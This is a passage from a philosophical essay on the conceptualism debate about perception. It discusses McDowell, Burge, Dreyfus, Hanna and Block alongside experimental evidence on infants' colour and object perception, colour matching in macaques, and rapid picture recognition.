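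Tyler Burge holds that the perceiver needs to understand even less. In work published from 1993 onwards, he distinguishes two kinds of warrant for a belief: a *justification*, which consists in having a reason the thinker can grasp, and an *entitlement*, which the thinker need not understand or even be able to think about. For Burge, what a perceptual state represents depends on regular connections between states of that type and things in the environment. When the perceptual system is working normally and there are no grounds for doubt, these connections entitle a person to rely on their perception. A small child who sees a bird may therefore be entitled to believe that it is there without any concept of reliability, experience or reasons.

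On this account, experience can warrant a belief without giving the believer a reason in McDowell's sense. Burge can thus accept that reasons must be conceptual and still deny that perceptual knowledge depends on them. Unlike a simple reliabilist, he bases the warrant on the nature of the perceptual state, not just its record of success.

### Seeing the reason as a reason

Conceptualists answer that accounts of this kind explain why a belief is worth having but not why it seems worth having to the person who has it. Philosophers often tell a story about workers who sort newly hatched chicks by sex with great accuracy but have no idea how they do it. A worker inclined to say "male" can see no reason to say it, however reliable his inclination is. Conceptualists say that if the content of experience is nonconceptual, someone who sees a bird and believes it is there is in much the same position.

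The comparison is unfair to Heck and Peacocke. They think that the person is conscious of how the bird looks and believes what he does because of it. The worker in the story has nothing similar to go on. The comparison is a better objection to Burge, but he would probably answer that small children know many things by sight without being able to assess how they know them.

Appreciating a reason might mean responding to the experience *as* a reason, for example by giving up a belief about colour on discovering that the lamp is tinted. A person could do this even if the experience contained no concepts. It might instead mean judging that the experience is a good reason. That judgment requires the concept of a reason, which the person would not get just by having an experience that contains the concept *red*. So McDowell and Brewer need a standard that is stronger than responding to reasons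 but that conceptual experience would by itself help people meet.

Cahen traces the whole dispute to three claims that are plausible separately but cannot all be true:

* *Perceptual reason*: some perceptions provide reasons.
* *Exclusivity*: only beliefs provide reasons.
* *Bifurcation*: no perception is a belief.

The claims have to be about providing reasons *directly*, since otherwise one could say that a perception provides a reason only by first causing a belief. Cahen also weakens exclusivity to say that only states *like* beliefs can provide reasons, meaning states whose contents the subject can use as premises. McDowell then has to say that perception is like belief in this respect. Byrne goes further and holds that believing is part of perceiving. Davidson denies that perceptions provide reasons at all.

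Cahen would give up exclusivity. According to the dissertation, it seems compelling because philosophers model having a reason on being able to set out an argument, but people often act for reasons they cannot set out. Somebody who knows nothing about volcanoes may take the sight of one erupting as a reason to run. Cahen also describes a sergeant in Mosul who halts his platoon because "something just seemed off", moments before a nearby car bomb explodes. The sergeant can't say what he saw, so his case may be too much like the chick sorter's. The volcano is a better example, although a conceptualist might insist that anyone who runs from it has seen it as dangerous.

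Cahen agrees with the conceptualists that a theory of perceptual reasons has to explain why people *find* a belief or action reasonable, as well as why it is reasonable. But Cahen denies that people must be able to put what they see into words or premises.

### What McDowell gave up in 2009

McDowell introduced the cardinal in *Avoiding the Myth of the Given*, where he corrected two of his earlier views. One was his assumption in *Mind and World* that people's experience must contain everything they know just by looking. The bird watcher's experience would then contain the concept *cardinal*, which could not be part of the experience of someone unable to recognise cardinals. By 2009 McDowell thought that the bird might look the same to both people. On this view, the experience makes the bird visually present, and the bird watcher can recognise it as a cardinal without the concept *cardinal*,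 or even *bird*, being part of the experience. McDowell suggests that the experience involves only concepts of properties such as colour, shape and size.

He also gave up the claim that experience has propositional content. On his revised view, experience presents a red thing on the fence rather than the fact *that something red is on the fence*. He calls this content *intuitional*, after Kant's term for what the senses provide. It resembles the phrase "that red thing" more than the sentence "that thing is red". He still counts it as conceptual, because it draws on the capacities people use in judgement and because any part of it could go directly into a judgement. So he agrees with Block that perception is nonpropositional but disagrees that it is nonconceptual.

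Gersel and colleagues argue that the example of the cardinal undermines the original argument. If the bird watcher's experience presents only a red thing of a certain shape, its content doesn't imply that the thing is a cardinal, because other things can be red and have that shape. The bird watcher would need a further premise, such as that cardinals are the only such birds in the area, which nobody sees. The bird watcher would then know by inference that the bird was a cardinal, and McDowell denies that this knowledge is inferential. So the bird watcher can't examine the reason by comparing the content of the experience with the content of the belief.

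To fill the gap, Gersel and colleagues turn to McDowell's reading of Sellars. Someone who says that a tie is green can defend the claim by saying that the light is good and that he knows green when he sees it. He is defending his authority to make such judgements, not comparing the judgement with the content of his experience. The bird watcher can likewise say that she knows cardinals when she sees them. But if this *Authority Model* can justify judgements about cardinals, it could also justify judgements about colours, and it doesn't require experience to contain concepts.

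McDowell says that experience itself entitles people to judge that something is red, but only plays a part in entitling the bird watcher to judge that a bird is a cardinal. He would still have to explain why experience could not reveal a thing's redness without concepts. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the argument from reasons, because it relies only on what McDowell himself says about the cardinal.

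Others have drawn different conclusions from his change of mind. *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) rejects both corrections and prefers the earlier theory. Brewer, in *Perception and Content*, abandons the idea that experience represents the world and argues that perception presents people with the physical things themselves. If Brewer is right, seeing a bird can give someone a reason to believe it is there without having any content, conceptual or otherwise.

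### Fast chess

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who drew on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, thought McDowell was wrong to put concepts into skilled activity. In his 2005 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he argued that beginners follow rules but experts respond directly to what a situation calls for. He called this *absorbed coping*. A master playing blitz chess, in which each side has a few minutes for the whole game, has no time to analyse the position and simply sees what to do. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a book about the debate, Dreyfus thinks experts will generally be unable to give reasons for what they do.

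Dreyfus accused McDowell of escaping the Myth of the Given but falling into a "Myth of the Mental". Masters explains this myth as the idea that pure perception is impossible, so perception and coping must always be conceptual. Dreyfus also cited the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who began to miss easy throws to first base when he thought about how to make them.

McDowell replied that people can use concepts without deliberating. A chess master may have to stop playing to explain a move, but the explanation can express an understanding that the master already used in making it. Dreyfus rightly objected that having an ability doesn't mean always using it. The master might explain the move by looking at the board afresh, so the explanation doesn't show which abilities produced the move.

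But Knoblauch's difficulty shows that deliberate attention can spoil a throw, and McDowell never said that using a concept takes deliberate attention. So it doesn't show that concepts are absent from skilled action. The more serious problem is finding anything that would count against his view. If someone can use a concept without judging or reflecting, we need other evidence to distinguish using it from merely having it. The ability to recombine concepts that Evans described may not help, since a player can have that ability without using it while moving.

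Montero (2019), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, questions an assumption that Dreyfus and McDowell share by arguing that chess players deliberate consciously even in games that give each player one minute in total. Her evidence includes two small studies of chess players and players' own reports. If she is right, fast chess is a poor example of action without thought. That does not settle whether thought is involved in catching a ball or walking across a cluttered room, where there is less to deliberate about. If people do these things without using concepts, perception can guide action without concepts, even if justifying beliefs requires them.

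### The dispute over Kant

McDowell took Kant to support his view, but Kant also wrote that "intuition by no means requires the functions of thinking". In *The Myth of the Given and the Grip of the Given*, Hanna (2011) develops a nonconceptualism that he considers Kantian. He uses the phrase "Myth of the Myth" for the belief, which he thinks mistaken, that nonconceptual content must be raw sensation that concepts have yet to organise. On his view, nonconceptual content represents particular things and their positions from the perceiver's standpoint, and tracks them over time to guide action. Adults share this capacity with infants and other animals, and he thinks their ability to reason grows out of it.

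Hanna's main example comes from Kant's discussion of left and right hands. A left hand and its mirror image can match in every length and angle, but the same glove will not fit both. Hanna thinks people grasp this difference through how things are oriented around their own bodies, and that concepts alone could not capture it. A conceptualist might reply that "on this side" expresses a demonstrative concept, but Hanna would say that a person must already perceive the difference to understand the phrase.

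Hanna is right that nonconceptual content need not be raw sensation, as Peacocke's theory shows. But this answers only part of McDowell's charge. In the passage Hanna quotes, McDowell describes the Myth of the Given as the idea that the senses *by themselves* can make things available for rational thought. Content that locates a bird precisely still has to give the perceiver a reason to believe the bird is there. Hanna calls such content "proto-rational", meaning that reason develops from it, but to answer McDowell he must also explain how it supports a particular belief.

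Critics also dispute Hanna's reading of Kant. Kant's remark about intuition comes just after he says that appearances *could* be such that the understanding could make nothing of them. Conceptualist readers think he raises this possibility to rule it out later. Chaturvedi reports that other scholars read Kant as a moderate nonconceptualist who held only the state view, whereas Hanna's nonconceptualism is a form of the content view.

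## Infants who tell blue from green before they know colour words

Hanna thinks that adults share a nonconceptual way of perceiving with infants. Experiments can help to show whether infants do perceive without concepts, and Block bases his main argument on how they see colour:

1. By the age of about six months, infants perceive colours as belonging to categories such as blue and green.
2. Until they are about eleven months old, they do not normally use concepts of colours.
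3. So it is possible to perceive a colour category without using a concept of it.

This argument threatens weak conceptualism. The case of the unnamed red did not refute that view, because red27 is an exact shade and not a category. But blue is a category, so if a seven-month-old sees two different shades as blue without using a concept of blue, weak conceptualism is false.

The argument fails on the most lenient standard for concepts, because any infant who satisfied the first premise would already have colour concepts. Block uses a stricter standard, which requires a concept to function in reasoning or deciding. Children may have colour concepts in this sense well before they have the words. In 1877 Charles Darwin wrote that two or three of his children, at an age when they could name all common objects, seemed "quite incapable of affixing the right names to the colors". In 1980 Mabel Rice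 taught the words "red" and "green" to two- and three-year-olds who knew no colour words, and most of them needed over 1,000 trials. But Nancy Soja found in 1994 that many two-year-olds who were only guessing at colour words could still use colour to tell their own toy from the experimenter's. Block therefore holds that infants perceive colour categories from four to six months and begin to have colour concepts at around eleven or twelve months, while children learn colour words from about three years.

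### Evidence that infants see colour categories

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from experiments that show an infant one colour until the infant looks at it less, and then show a new colour. If the infant looks longer again, the new colour presumably seems different. In 1976 Bornstein, Kessen and Weiskopf found that four-month-olds looked longer at a new colour from a different category, but not at one from the same category, although the colours in each pair were equally far apart in wavelength. However, equal steps in wavelength do not always look equally large, so the colours from different categories may simply have looked less alike.

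In 2017 Alice Skelton and colleagues tested 179 infants aged four to six months on hues from all round the colour circle, according to Live Science's *Babies Can Sort Colors Before They Learn the Words for Them*. Separate groups saw 13 different pairs of hues, according to *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, a later analysis of the same data. Each infant saw one hue of a pair on eight trials, and then saw it side by side with the other hue. For some pairs the infants preferred the new hue, and for others they had little or no preference. The results divided the hues into five groups, roughly red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Block reports that four of the five boundaries match boundaries that are common in the world's languages. He adds that infants can often see the difference between two hues that they treat alike in this test.

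An infant in such a test has to compare the new hue with a memory of the old one. E. J. Green, in *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, objects that the categories might therefore belong to memory and not to perception. Skelton and colleagues describe what they measured as "categorical recognition memory for hue" in their abstract (reprinted in Medical Xpress, 2017). The objection matters because Block counts working memory as partly cognitive. Block answers that a brief sensory memory would be enough for the test. But of the two sensory stores he has in mind, the one Sperling studied is brief and the other is easily overwritten by the next thing a person sees, so neither seems likely to preserve a hue from one trial to the next.

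In 2005, Franklin, Pilling and Davies showed four-month-olds a coloured patch on a background of a different colour but the same luminance, and timed how quickly the infants looked at the patch. The infants were faster when one colour was blue and the other green than when both colours came from the same category, although the colours in each pair were equally far apart on a standard colour scale. Memory is unlikely to explain the result, since the patch and the background were in view together. Green accepts that infants' perception is sensitive to the boundary between blue and green, but denies that this shows they perceive blue and green as categories.

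### The pull of focal shades

In Green's sense, a state represents a category *explicitly* if some separable part of it stands for that category and nothing more specific. The word "green" does this, but a photograph of a lawn does not. Block thinks that infants' visual systems represent colour categories explicitly, and that this is why a blue and a green look more different to infants than two blues that are equally far apart. He compares this to a rainbow, in which the wavelength changes smoothly but people see rough bands of colour.

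Green offers another explanation, the *perceptual magnet hypothesis*, which comes from research on how people hear speech sounds. On this hypothesis, people see shades near certain *focal shades*, such as a typical blue or a typical green, as closer to them than they are. Vision might work like this because the light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the surface's colour and the lighting, so the visual system has to estimate the colour. If it treats some colours as more probable than others, its estimates will shift towards the probable ones.

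Suppose that shades lie on a line from 0 to 10, with a focal green at 0, a focal blue at 10 and the boundary at 5, and that the infant sees each shade as lying halfway between its true position and the nearer focal shade. A shade at 4 then looks like 2, and a shade at 6 looks like 8, so two shades that are 2 steps apart look 6 steps apart. Shades at 2 and 4 are also 2 steps apart, but they look like 1 and 2, only 1 step apart. In general, the apparent distance between two shades is half the true distance, plus 5 steps if they are on opposite sides of the boundary.

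An infant who sees colours this way will find a blue patch more quickly on a green background than on a blue one, as Franklin's infants did. Yet nothing in the model stands for blue in general. The infant sees every patch as having some exact shade, although often not quite the right one. The model can also explain the bands in a rainbow, because the smooth range from 0 to 10 will look like two narrow bands, from 0 to 2.5 and from 7.5 to 10. A more realistic version, in which the pull changes gradually near the boundary, would soften the edges of the bands without removing them.

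Green cites a 2015 experiment by Gi-Yeul Bae and colleagues as evidence for such a pull. Adults saw a coloured square and tried to click on the matching colour on a colour wheel. Their choices shifted towards the shades that other people had picked as the best examples of colour words, even when the square and the wheel were both in view, and shifted further when the square disappeared first. But if the pull changed the look of the square and the wheel equally, the correct colour on the wheel should still have looked like the best match. So the pull must have affected the square more, or part of the shift arose when people compared the two or made their choice. Bae and colleagues preferred a model with colour categories but could not rule out one without them.

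Language may also affect the results with adults. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports no extra sensitivity to colour differences at the boundary between purple and pink, and pink is not one of the infants' categories. This would make sense if only some boundaries come from early vision and people develop others later, but the mechanism is still unclear, according to the same paper.

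### Colour matching in monkeys

Macaque monkeys see colour almost as humans do but have no language. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, trained four of them to match colours. A monkey saw a disc in one of 64 colours, waited 600 to 900 milliseconds, and then chose among four discs by looking at one. It got a reward only for choosing the exact match. Across 209,456 trials, the monkeys' mistakes leaned towards a peach colour and a teal colour, as if the monkeys shared two categories.

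However, Garside and colleagues showed that such a pattern could arise in two ways. If a monkey has a category centred on teal, it will mistake shades far from teal for shades nearer teal more often than the reverse. If shades around teal merely look more alike than the colour scale implies, it will make both mistakes equally often. The four monkeys' shared biases fitted the second explanation. One monkey also had a real category of its own, for pea green, which shows that the method can detect a category and that forming one does not require language. The researchers also reanalysed earlier data from human adults and found evidence of both shared categories and uneven spacing in the colour scale.

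They concluded that vision alone does not give people shared colour categories, and that language or something like it is probably needed to align them. They also pointed out that the infants in earlier experiments were already several months old and had grown up among people who use colour categories. This doesn't show that the infants had no categories, but it is another reason for caution about Franklin's result, which depends on a scale that may understate how different some blues and greens look.

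The monkeys also provide an example of what Green describes, a shared distortion in how colours look that involves no shared category. But it is the opposite of the distortion Green needs for infants, because shades around teal, between blue and green, seem to look more alike to the monkeys and less alike to human infants. This comparison is rough, since the studies may not have measured colour differences in the same way, but it makes it less likely that the infants' pattern comes simply from the kind of colour vision they share with monkeys.

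If the magnet hypothesis is right, Block's first premise is unsupported and his argument does not refute weak conceptualism. But weak conceptualists could then no longer use colour as an example of the perception they say requires concepts. They would need better examples, such as seeing that something is alive or that one event causes another. The result would fit older forms of nonconceptualism equally well. Green quotes Heck, who sees no reason to think that, strictly speaking, "anything ever looks blue to anyone". On Heck's view, people see exact shades and only afterwards judge that they are blue.

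### Colour changes behind a screen

Block's second premise relies on experiments about what infants expect. In 1999 Teresa Wilcox showed infants an object that passed behind a screen too narrow to hide two objects. Sometimes a different object came out on the other side. Infants of four and a half months looked longer when a box went in and a ball came out, which suggests that the change surprised them. At seven and a half months they also looked longer when a toy duck went in and a truck came out. But they had to be eleven and a half months old before they looked longer when a red ball went in and a green ball came out.

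Tremoulet, Leslie and Hall tested twelve-month-olds in 2000. One object came out from behind a screen and went back, and then a second object did the same. The screen then rose to show either those two objects or two that were identical to each other. Infants looked longer at the identical pair if the first two objects had differed in shape, but not if they had differed only in colour. Block points out that the infants had to remember the first object for about four seconds while they watched the second, which would have erased a purely sensory memory. He infers that they kept its shape in working memory, where it was available for thought, but didn't use its colour in the same way.

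He claims only that there is at least a little evidence that these infants have full concepts of shape, and none that they have concepts of colour. Poor colour vision cannot explain the difference, since four- to six-month-olds can distinguish colours almost as well as adults.

Six-month-old infants would rather look at a normally coloured face than a blue one. Block thinks this preference need not involve knowing what colour faces are, because the visual system can itself associate familiar things with their usual colours. If he is right, an infant's attention can depend on a learned link between a colour and a kind of thing, even though the infant has no concept of the colour.

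### Why the infants might not have been surprised

Green argues that infants can fail to look surprised for several reasons, and distinguishes three models:

1. The infants did not apply concepts to the colours, so they did not notice the change.
2. They applied a concept to each colour but did not compare the two, so they did not notice the change.
3. They applied concepts and noticed the change, but did not find it important enough to be surprising.

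Only the first model supports Block. The third is somewhat plausible, because objects often seem to change colour when they move from sunlight into shade. An infant could notice a ball's new colour and still take it to be the same ball.

One piece of evidence that infants do use colour comes from a training experiment. In 2004 Wilcox and Catherine Chapa showed seven-and-a-half-month-olds someone using a red container to pour salt and a green one to pound a peg. The infants then looked longer when a red ball went behind the narrow screen and a green one came out. Block replies that the training may have led the infants to notice colour for the first time, and that even if they formed a rudimentary concept of colour, it may have played no part in their perception. Green thinks it more likely that they already had colour concepts and that the training prompted them to use these, since acquiring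 a new concept would be a very large step in so short a time.

But Wilcox's later work gives Block some support. Training infants under nine and a half months with red and green tended not to help them with yellow and blue, or with purple and orange. If they already had a full set of colour concepts and needed only to learn that colour mattered, we would expect the training to help with these pairs too. But they may have learned only that the difference between red and green mattered.

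Zsuzsa Kaldy and Erik Blaser found in 2009 that if a colour change was striking enough, infants did not need training to notice it. They began by measuring how often nine-month-olds looked first at the more eye-catching of two objects, and used the results to find a colour difference and a shape difference that attracted attention equally. They then showed a new group of nine-month-olds an object that moved behind a screen for two seconds. When the screen was removed, some infants saw the same object, and others saw one with a different shape or colour. The infants looked longer at both kinds of change, but their surprise lasted over three trials for colour and faded after the first for shape.

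A 2010 study by Rebecca Woods and Wilcox gives more mixed support. Seven-and-a-half-month-olds looked longer when a ball's colour and luminance changed together, but not when either changed alone. The two usually change together in natural conditions, so the combined change may have been easier to notice or seemed more important.

Block had anticipated the suggestion that colour is less striking than shape, and answered that this might explain why infants normally lack colour concepts. But Kaldy and Blaser's result suggests that untrained infants sometimes use colour. Green concludes that infants ordinarily apply concepts to colours, and that the second or third model is therefore more likely than the first. Block's list of publications includes replies to several critics of his book, but none to this paper.

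Green's conclusion goes further than the evidence. To be surprised when a yellow object turns redder, an infant only needs to remember roughly how the object first looked. It doesn't have to classify the object as yellow, or use a representation that it could also apply to a banana or a different shade of yellow. Block's conclusion also requires only one case in which an infant perceives a colour category without using a concept of it. Wilcox's untrained infants might provide one, even if Kaldy and Blaser's infants were using concepts.

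Block also has some evidence against the third model. For his 2010 doctoral thesis, Jean-Rémy Hochmann showed twelve-month-olds pairs of objects that predicted where an interesting toy would appear. The infants learned to look to the correct side when the signal was matching shapes, but showed no statistically significant learning when it was matching colours. Infants who noticed colours but thought them too changeable to identify an object could still have used them to predict the toy. But the failure to find an effect is weak evidence, especially from a single unpublished experiment.

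Green answers that infants might use colour concepts to see colours and still not use them to predict anything. In his lecture notes Origins of Mind, Stephen Butterfill calls a similar defence possible but "desperate". A concept is supposed to be reusable in thought, so it is hard to see why something the infant can never use outside perception should count as one. Green's defence is less desperate, because trained infants do use colour when they form expectations, but it depends on treating these expectations as conceptual.

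Green openly assumes that infants need concepts to form expectations, because otherwise the experiments would not bear on the dispute. If infants can form expectations without concepts, whether a red ball surprises them does not show whether they have the concept *red*. The experiments would instead suggest that seeing a colour can change what an infant expects without the infant applying a concept to it.

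### A man who could sort colours but not name them

Block argues that adults also perceive colour categories without concepts. His best example is a man who had been an insurance company's expert on car paint before a stroke left him severely impaired at naming colours other than black, white and grey. He sometimes worked out a colour's name by reasoning, for example, that a sample was the colour of blood and so must be red.

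Researchers also showed him circles whose top and bottom halves were different colours, and asked him to choose the one whose two colours belonged to the same category. His performance was at the low end of the normal range. Whether he could name a colour correctly did not predict whether he could categorise it correctly, which suggests that the two abilities depend on different brain processes.

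But the patient's inability to name colours doesn't show that he lacked colour concepts. When he was told the names of 20 things with typical colours, he gave the right colour for 16. He also knew that blood is red, so he could still think about red. The stroke may have cut the connection between seeing a colour and finding its name without damaging whatever he used to see that two colours belonged together. A weak conceptualist could say that he used a concept to see this.

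### Recognising pictures in 13 milliseconds

Weak conceptualists can also appeal to how fast people recognise things. In 2014 Mary Potter and colleagues showed people 6 or 12 pictures in rapid succession, some for only 13 milliseconds each, a speed at which a series of 12 takes less time than a blink. The viewers read a short description, such as "flowers" or "bear catching fish", just before or just after the series, and said whether any picture had matched it. They did better than chance even at the highest speed, and even when the description came afterwards.

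The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argued in 2017 that this leaves no time for thought to classify the pictures after perception has finished, so perception itself must supply the concepts. He thinks it supplies only some concepts, mainly *basic-level* ones such as *bird*, which are more specific than *animal* but less specific than *hooded warbler*.

Block answers that the brain can go on processing one picture after the next has appeared, and one can give the same answer to Thompson's appeal to such experiments. Block borrows the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe's comparison with a car wash, where one car can be drying while another is being washed, and they get in each other's way only if both reach the same stage at once. The description came 200 milliseconds after the last picture, and viewers could take as long as they liked to answer, so they had time to apply concepts after seeing the pictures.

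Block cites as support a 2016 study by Maguire and Howe, who followed briefly shown pictures with different kinds of pattern. Patterns of lines and edges prevented viewers from recognising pictures shown for 13 or 27 milliseconds, but not those shown for 53. Early vision registers lines and edges, so Block infers that the pictures shown for less time were still at an early stage of processing when the pattern appeared. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking, by Ned Block* (2024), Mandelbaum replies that viewers could still recognise the 13-millisecond pictures with two of the four kinds of pattern, and needed only slightly longer exposures with the others. These results confirm that a very brief glimpse can be enough for recognition, but they don't show that the brain finished classifying the picture during the glimpse.

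Mandelbaum says that his case does not depend on these exposure times. People can move their eyes to a face in about 100 milliseconds, including the time taken to respond, and they tend to look at the face even when asked to find a vehicle. Block had already replied to similar evidence about animals, where the quickest eye movements took about 120 milliseconds. He suggested that people use concepts beforehand to prepare to look towards any animal, and that a nonconceptual perceptual category then triggers the movement. Such preparation can't explain why people look at faces when they are trying to find vehicles. But an eye movement that goes against what a person is trying to do gives little reason to think the person used a concept of a face.

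Mandelbaum's other evidence is a 2005 experiment by Grill-Spector and Kanwisher, which found that as soon as people could tell that a picture contained an object, they knew its basic-level category. Recognising it more specifically, such as a flower as a rose, took longer. This suggests that seeing an object and placing it in a basic-level category are closely connected. The category could still be one of Block's nonconceptual ones, since the experiment measured when people classified the object and not whether they could use that classification in reasoning.

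Mandelbaum also gives an evolutionary argument. People notice snakes and spiders unusually quickly, and he thinks a system for detecting snakes would be of little use unless it produced the concept *snake*, because the person has to know what to avoid. But a person can jump back from a snake without being able to think that snakes lay eggs, or that this one is smaller than yesterday's. A perceptual category connected directly to fear and retreat could save the person's life just as quickly, even if the person could do nothing else with it.

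## Infants watching hidden objects and animals comparing amounts

Infants and animals matter to the dispute about concepts because they may perceive the world without having any. Peacocke and others use the continuity argument to show that some adult perception is nonconceptual. Its premises are that some creatures without concepts perceive things as being a certain way, and that adult humans share some of these perceptions. Roskies notes that Evans already cited such similarities as a reason for introducing nonconceptual content. In *Modest Nonconceptualism* (2015), Eva Schmidt uses the argument to support the claim that someone could be in a given perceptual state without using concepts for everything it represents. Cunningham, in *Eva Schmidt’s Modest Nonconceptualism*, reports that Schmidt gives three arguments, about memory, animals and learning, and thinks only the one about animals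 and infants supports this claim. That makes sense, because a creature that has the perception but lacks the concept would be an actual case of what Schmidt says is possible. Her claim is also less open to Speaks's objection that two perceivers may share a content although only one of them has to grasp it. If the adult and the infant are in the same type of state, the infant shows that the state doesn't require the concept.

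### Whether people and cats see alike

Nearly everyone accepts that cats and babies perceive something, so philosophers have argued mainly about the second premise. Peacocke calls its denial the "hard line", the view that an animal with few or no concepts can't have any of the conscious perceptual states through which adults represent the world. If so, it is never literally true that a cat sees a surface as sloping away at a certain distance in the sense that a person does. Peacocke finds this hard to accept, partly because the brain structures used for perception in the higher animals are much like those in humans.

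McDowell calls it "a plain fact that we share perception with mere animals", but he means only that animals are sensitive to features of their surroundings and act in response to them. He grants animals a "proto-subjectivity" close enough to human subjectivity that they are not the automata Descartes supposedly took them for.

McDowell explains what he thinks is special about people in a lecture published in Willaschek's *Reason and Nature* (2000). He says we understand what a concept is by thinking first of judgement, in which people freely make up their minds about how things are. Learning a language gives people this ability as a "second nature", and the world then activates the same ability when it affects their senses. A dog can acquire a second nature too, for example by learning to roll over on command. But McDowell thinks we understand this trick in the same way as we understand the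 dog's chasing a squirrel, whereas we have to understand responding to reasons in a distinct way.

El Kassar (2011), in *Das Argument der Tierwahrnehmung als Schlüssel in der Debatte um begriffliche Wahrnehmung*, discusses two defences of this position. McDowell says he wants to know how it is possible to make up one's mind about the world at all, and that creatures that never do so can't help answer that question. Marcus Willaschek poses a dilemma for proponents of the continuity argument. If they simply assume that people and animals share perceptual contents, they give no reason for the argument's main premise. If they infer the shared contents from similar sense organs, they beg the question, because conceptualists think that human perception depends on more than the sense organs. El Kassar doubts that either defence will persuade the critics, since both rely on the special place of humans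 among those who give and ask for reasons.

Willaschek is right that similar eyes don't prove similar contents, but we can also infer shared contents from what people and animals do. A person and a cat may both look at a gap, hesitate, jump, and fall short because they misjudged the distance. If the person's mistake shows that the gap looked narrower than it was, the simplest explanation of the cat's mistake is similar. Schmidt too rejects McDowell's division between mere sensitivity and genuine content. A state that can get a distance wrong seems to have accuracy conditions, which are all that content requires.

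According to Sachs (2011), in *The Shape of a Good Question*, McDowell's claim that humans are rational animals is part of his description of what any creature must be like to have a view of the world that its experience can correct. He does not regard it as an empirical discovery like the fact that humans walk on two legs. Findings about cats therefore can't refute it, but we also can't infer from it alone what cats see.

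### A screen that swings through a box

The first premise of the argument needs support as well, because a creature might react to light and sound without representing any objects. The best-known evidence about infants comes from an experiment the psychologist Renée Baillargeon published in 1987. She showed infants a screen that swung up and over through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. Then she placed a box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In one test the screen stopped when it reached the box, at about 112 degrees. In the other it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were no longer there.

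Infants aged four and a half months looked longer at the full swing, even though they were already familiar with that movement. Three-and-a-half-month-olds who had lost interest quickly at the start also looked longer at it. Infants who saw the same movements with no box in the way did not look longer at the full swing. Baillargeon concluded that infants expect a hidden box to continue to exist and to block the screen.

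Other psychologists have proposed simpler explanations. In 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer ran the experiment without its first stage, in which infants got used to the full swing. The infants looked longer at the full swing than at a shorter one, by about the same amount whether or not a box was in the way. Rivera and her colleagues concluded that infants just like to watch more movement. Others suggested that infants who had not completely lost interest in the full swing preferred it because it was familiar. Marshall Haith proposed that a fading sensory trace of the box might make infants look longer without any reasoning about the box.

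The preference for movement doesn't explain Baillargeon's control group, although her result is less secure than it first appeared. Experiments that don't measure looking give some independent support. In 1986 Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts showed five-month-olds an object on one side, then turned off the lights and took it away. The infants reached more often towards the side where it had been. They must have remembered something about where the object was, though a short-lived memory of a place would be enough.

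Elizabeth Spelke has tried to describe what infants take an object to be. In 1983 she and Philip Kellman showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid all but its two ends. Afterwards the infants looked longer at two short rods with a gap between them than at one long rod, which suggests they had seen the ends as parts of a single thing. They showed no preference if the rod had stayed still. Spelke explained results like these by four principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as cohesion, boundedness, rigidity and no action at a distance. Roughly, an object holds together, has edges that separate it from other objects, keeps its shape as it moves and affects other things only by touching them.

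### Whether infants have a concept of an object

Spelke holds that infants who follow these principles have a concept of an object and use it in a simple kind of physical reasoning. One of her reasons is that the principles seem to apply to touch as well as vision. In 1988 she and Arlette Streri gave four-month-olds two rings to hold under a cloth, one in each hand. The infants seemed to take the rings for one object when the rings moved rigidly together, and for two objects when each ring moved separately.

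The Generality Constraint counts against her view. Many psychologists think that infants' knowledge of objects belongs to a specialised system that evolved for that purpose and is largely separate from their other knowledge. If so, an infant can't use the ability to represent a hidden box in thoughts about other subjects, and by Evans's test that ability is not a concept.

An experiment with crackers suggests how narrow such a system can be. In 2002 Lisa Feigenson, Susan Carey and Marc Hauser dropped crackers one by one into two containers while infants of ten and twelve months watched. The infants crawled to the container with more when the choice was between one and two crackers, or two and three. They chose at random between two and four, and between three and six. Yet in 2000 Fei Xu and Spelke had found that six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16, which is the same ratio. Infants appear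 to have one system that follows up to about three hidden objects and another that estimates larger numbers, and they didn't use the second when there were too many crackers for the first. They may have been able to use it in an easier task.

Carey accepts much of this but still speaks of concepts. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) she describes infants' understanding of objects as "core cognition", which lies between perception and full conceptual thought. Like perception, it is innate, specialised and probably picture-like. It also resembles thought, because infants can use it to decide where to reach or crawl and because its content goes beyond what the senses register. Infants understand objects as solid and as continuing to exist when out of sight, and neither property can be reduced to colour or shape.

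Tyler Burge reaches the opposite conclusion in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He thinks the visual system itself represents things as bodies, by picking out bounded wholes and following them as they move and disappear behind other things. On his view, a way of representing bodies can be shared by sight and touch, and can keep track of a body for a few seconds after it vanishes, without being thought. He reserves concepts for states with the structure of propositions, and he sees no need to ascribe such states here. Clarke, a philosopher who has examined Carey's view, also sees reason to count core cognition as perceptual. He suggests that an analog format fits it better than a picture-like one and avoids well-known objections to treating object representations as icons.

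Carey and Burge agree about most of what infants can do. They disagree about whether representing something beyond colour and shape requires a concept, and Burge's position seems stronger. If a concept is something one can reuse in reasoning, a representation needs more than abstract content to be one, and the cracker experiments suggest that infants reuse these representations very little. But Burge's position gives the continuity argument a bolder conclusion, because what adults share with infants would then include seeing things *as bodies*.

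Cliona O'Doherty, Rhodri Cusack and colleagues recently scanned the brains of 130 two-month-olds who lay awake looking at pictures of things such as cats, birds and trees. Patterns of activity in the infants' higher visual areas already differed by category. Two-month-olds are too young to have learned these categories by naming or handling such things. But pictures of the same kind of thing tend to share shapes and textures, so the brain may group them without the infant being able to use the grouping.

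### Nine, ten, eighteen and twenty

Many animals can tell which of two groups is larger without counting. According to Clarke and Beck, in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, the orthodox explanation is that humans and many other animals have an *approximate number system*. Its states are *analog magnitudes*, meaning that some quantity in the brain increases with the number it represents, as mercury in a thermometer rises with temperature.

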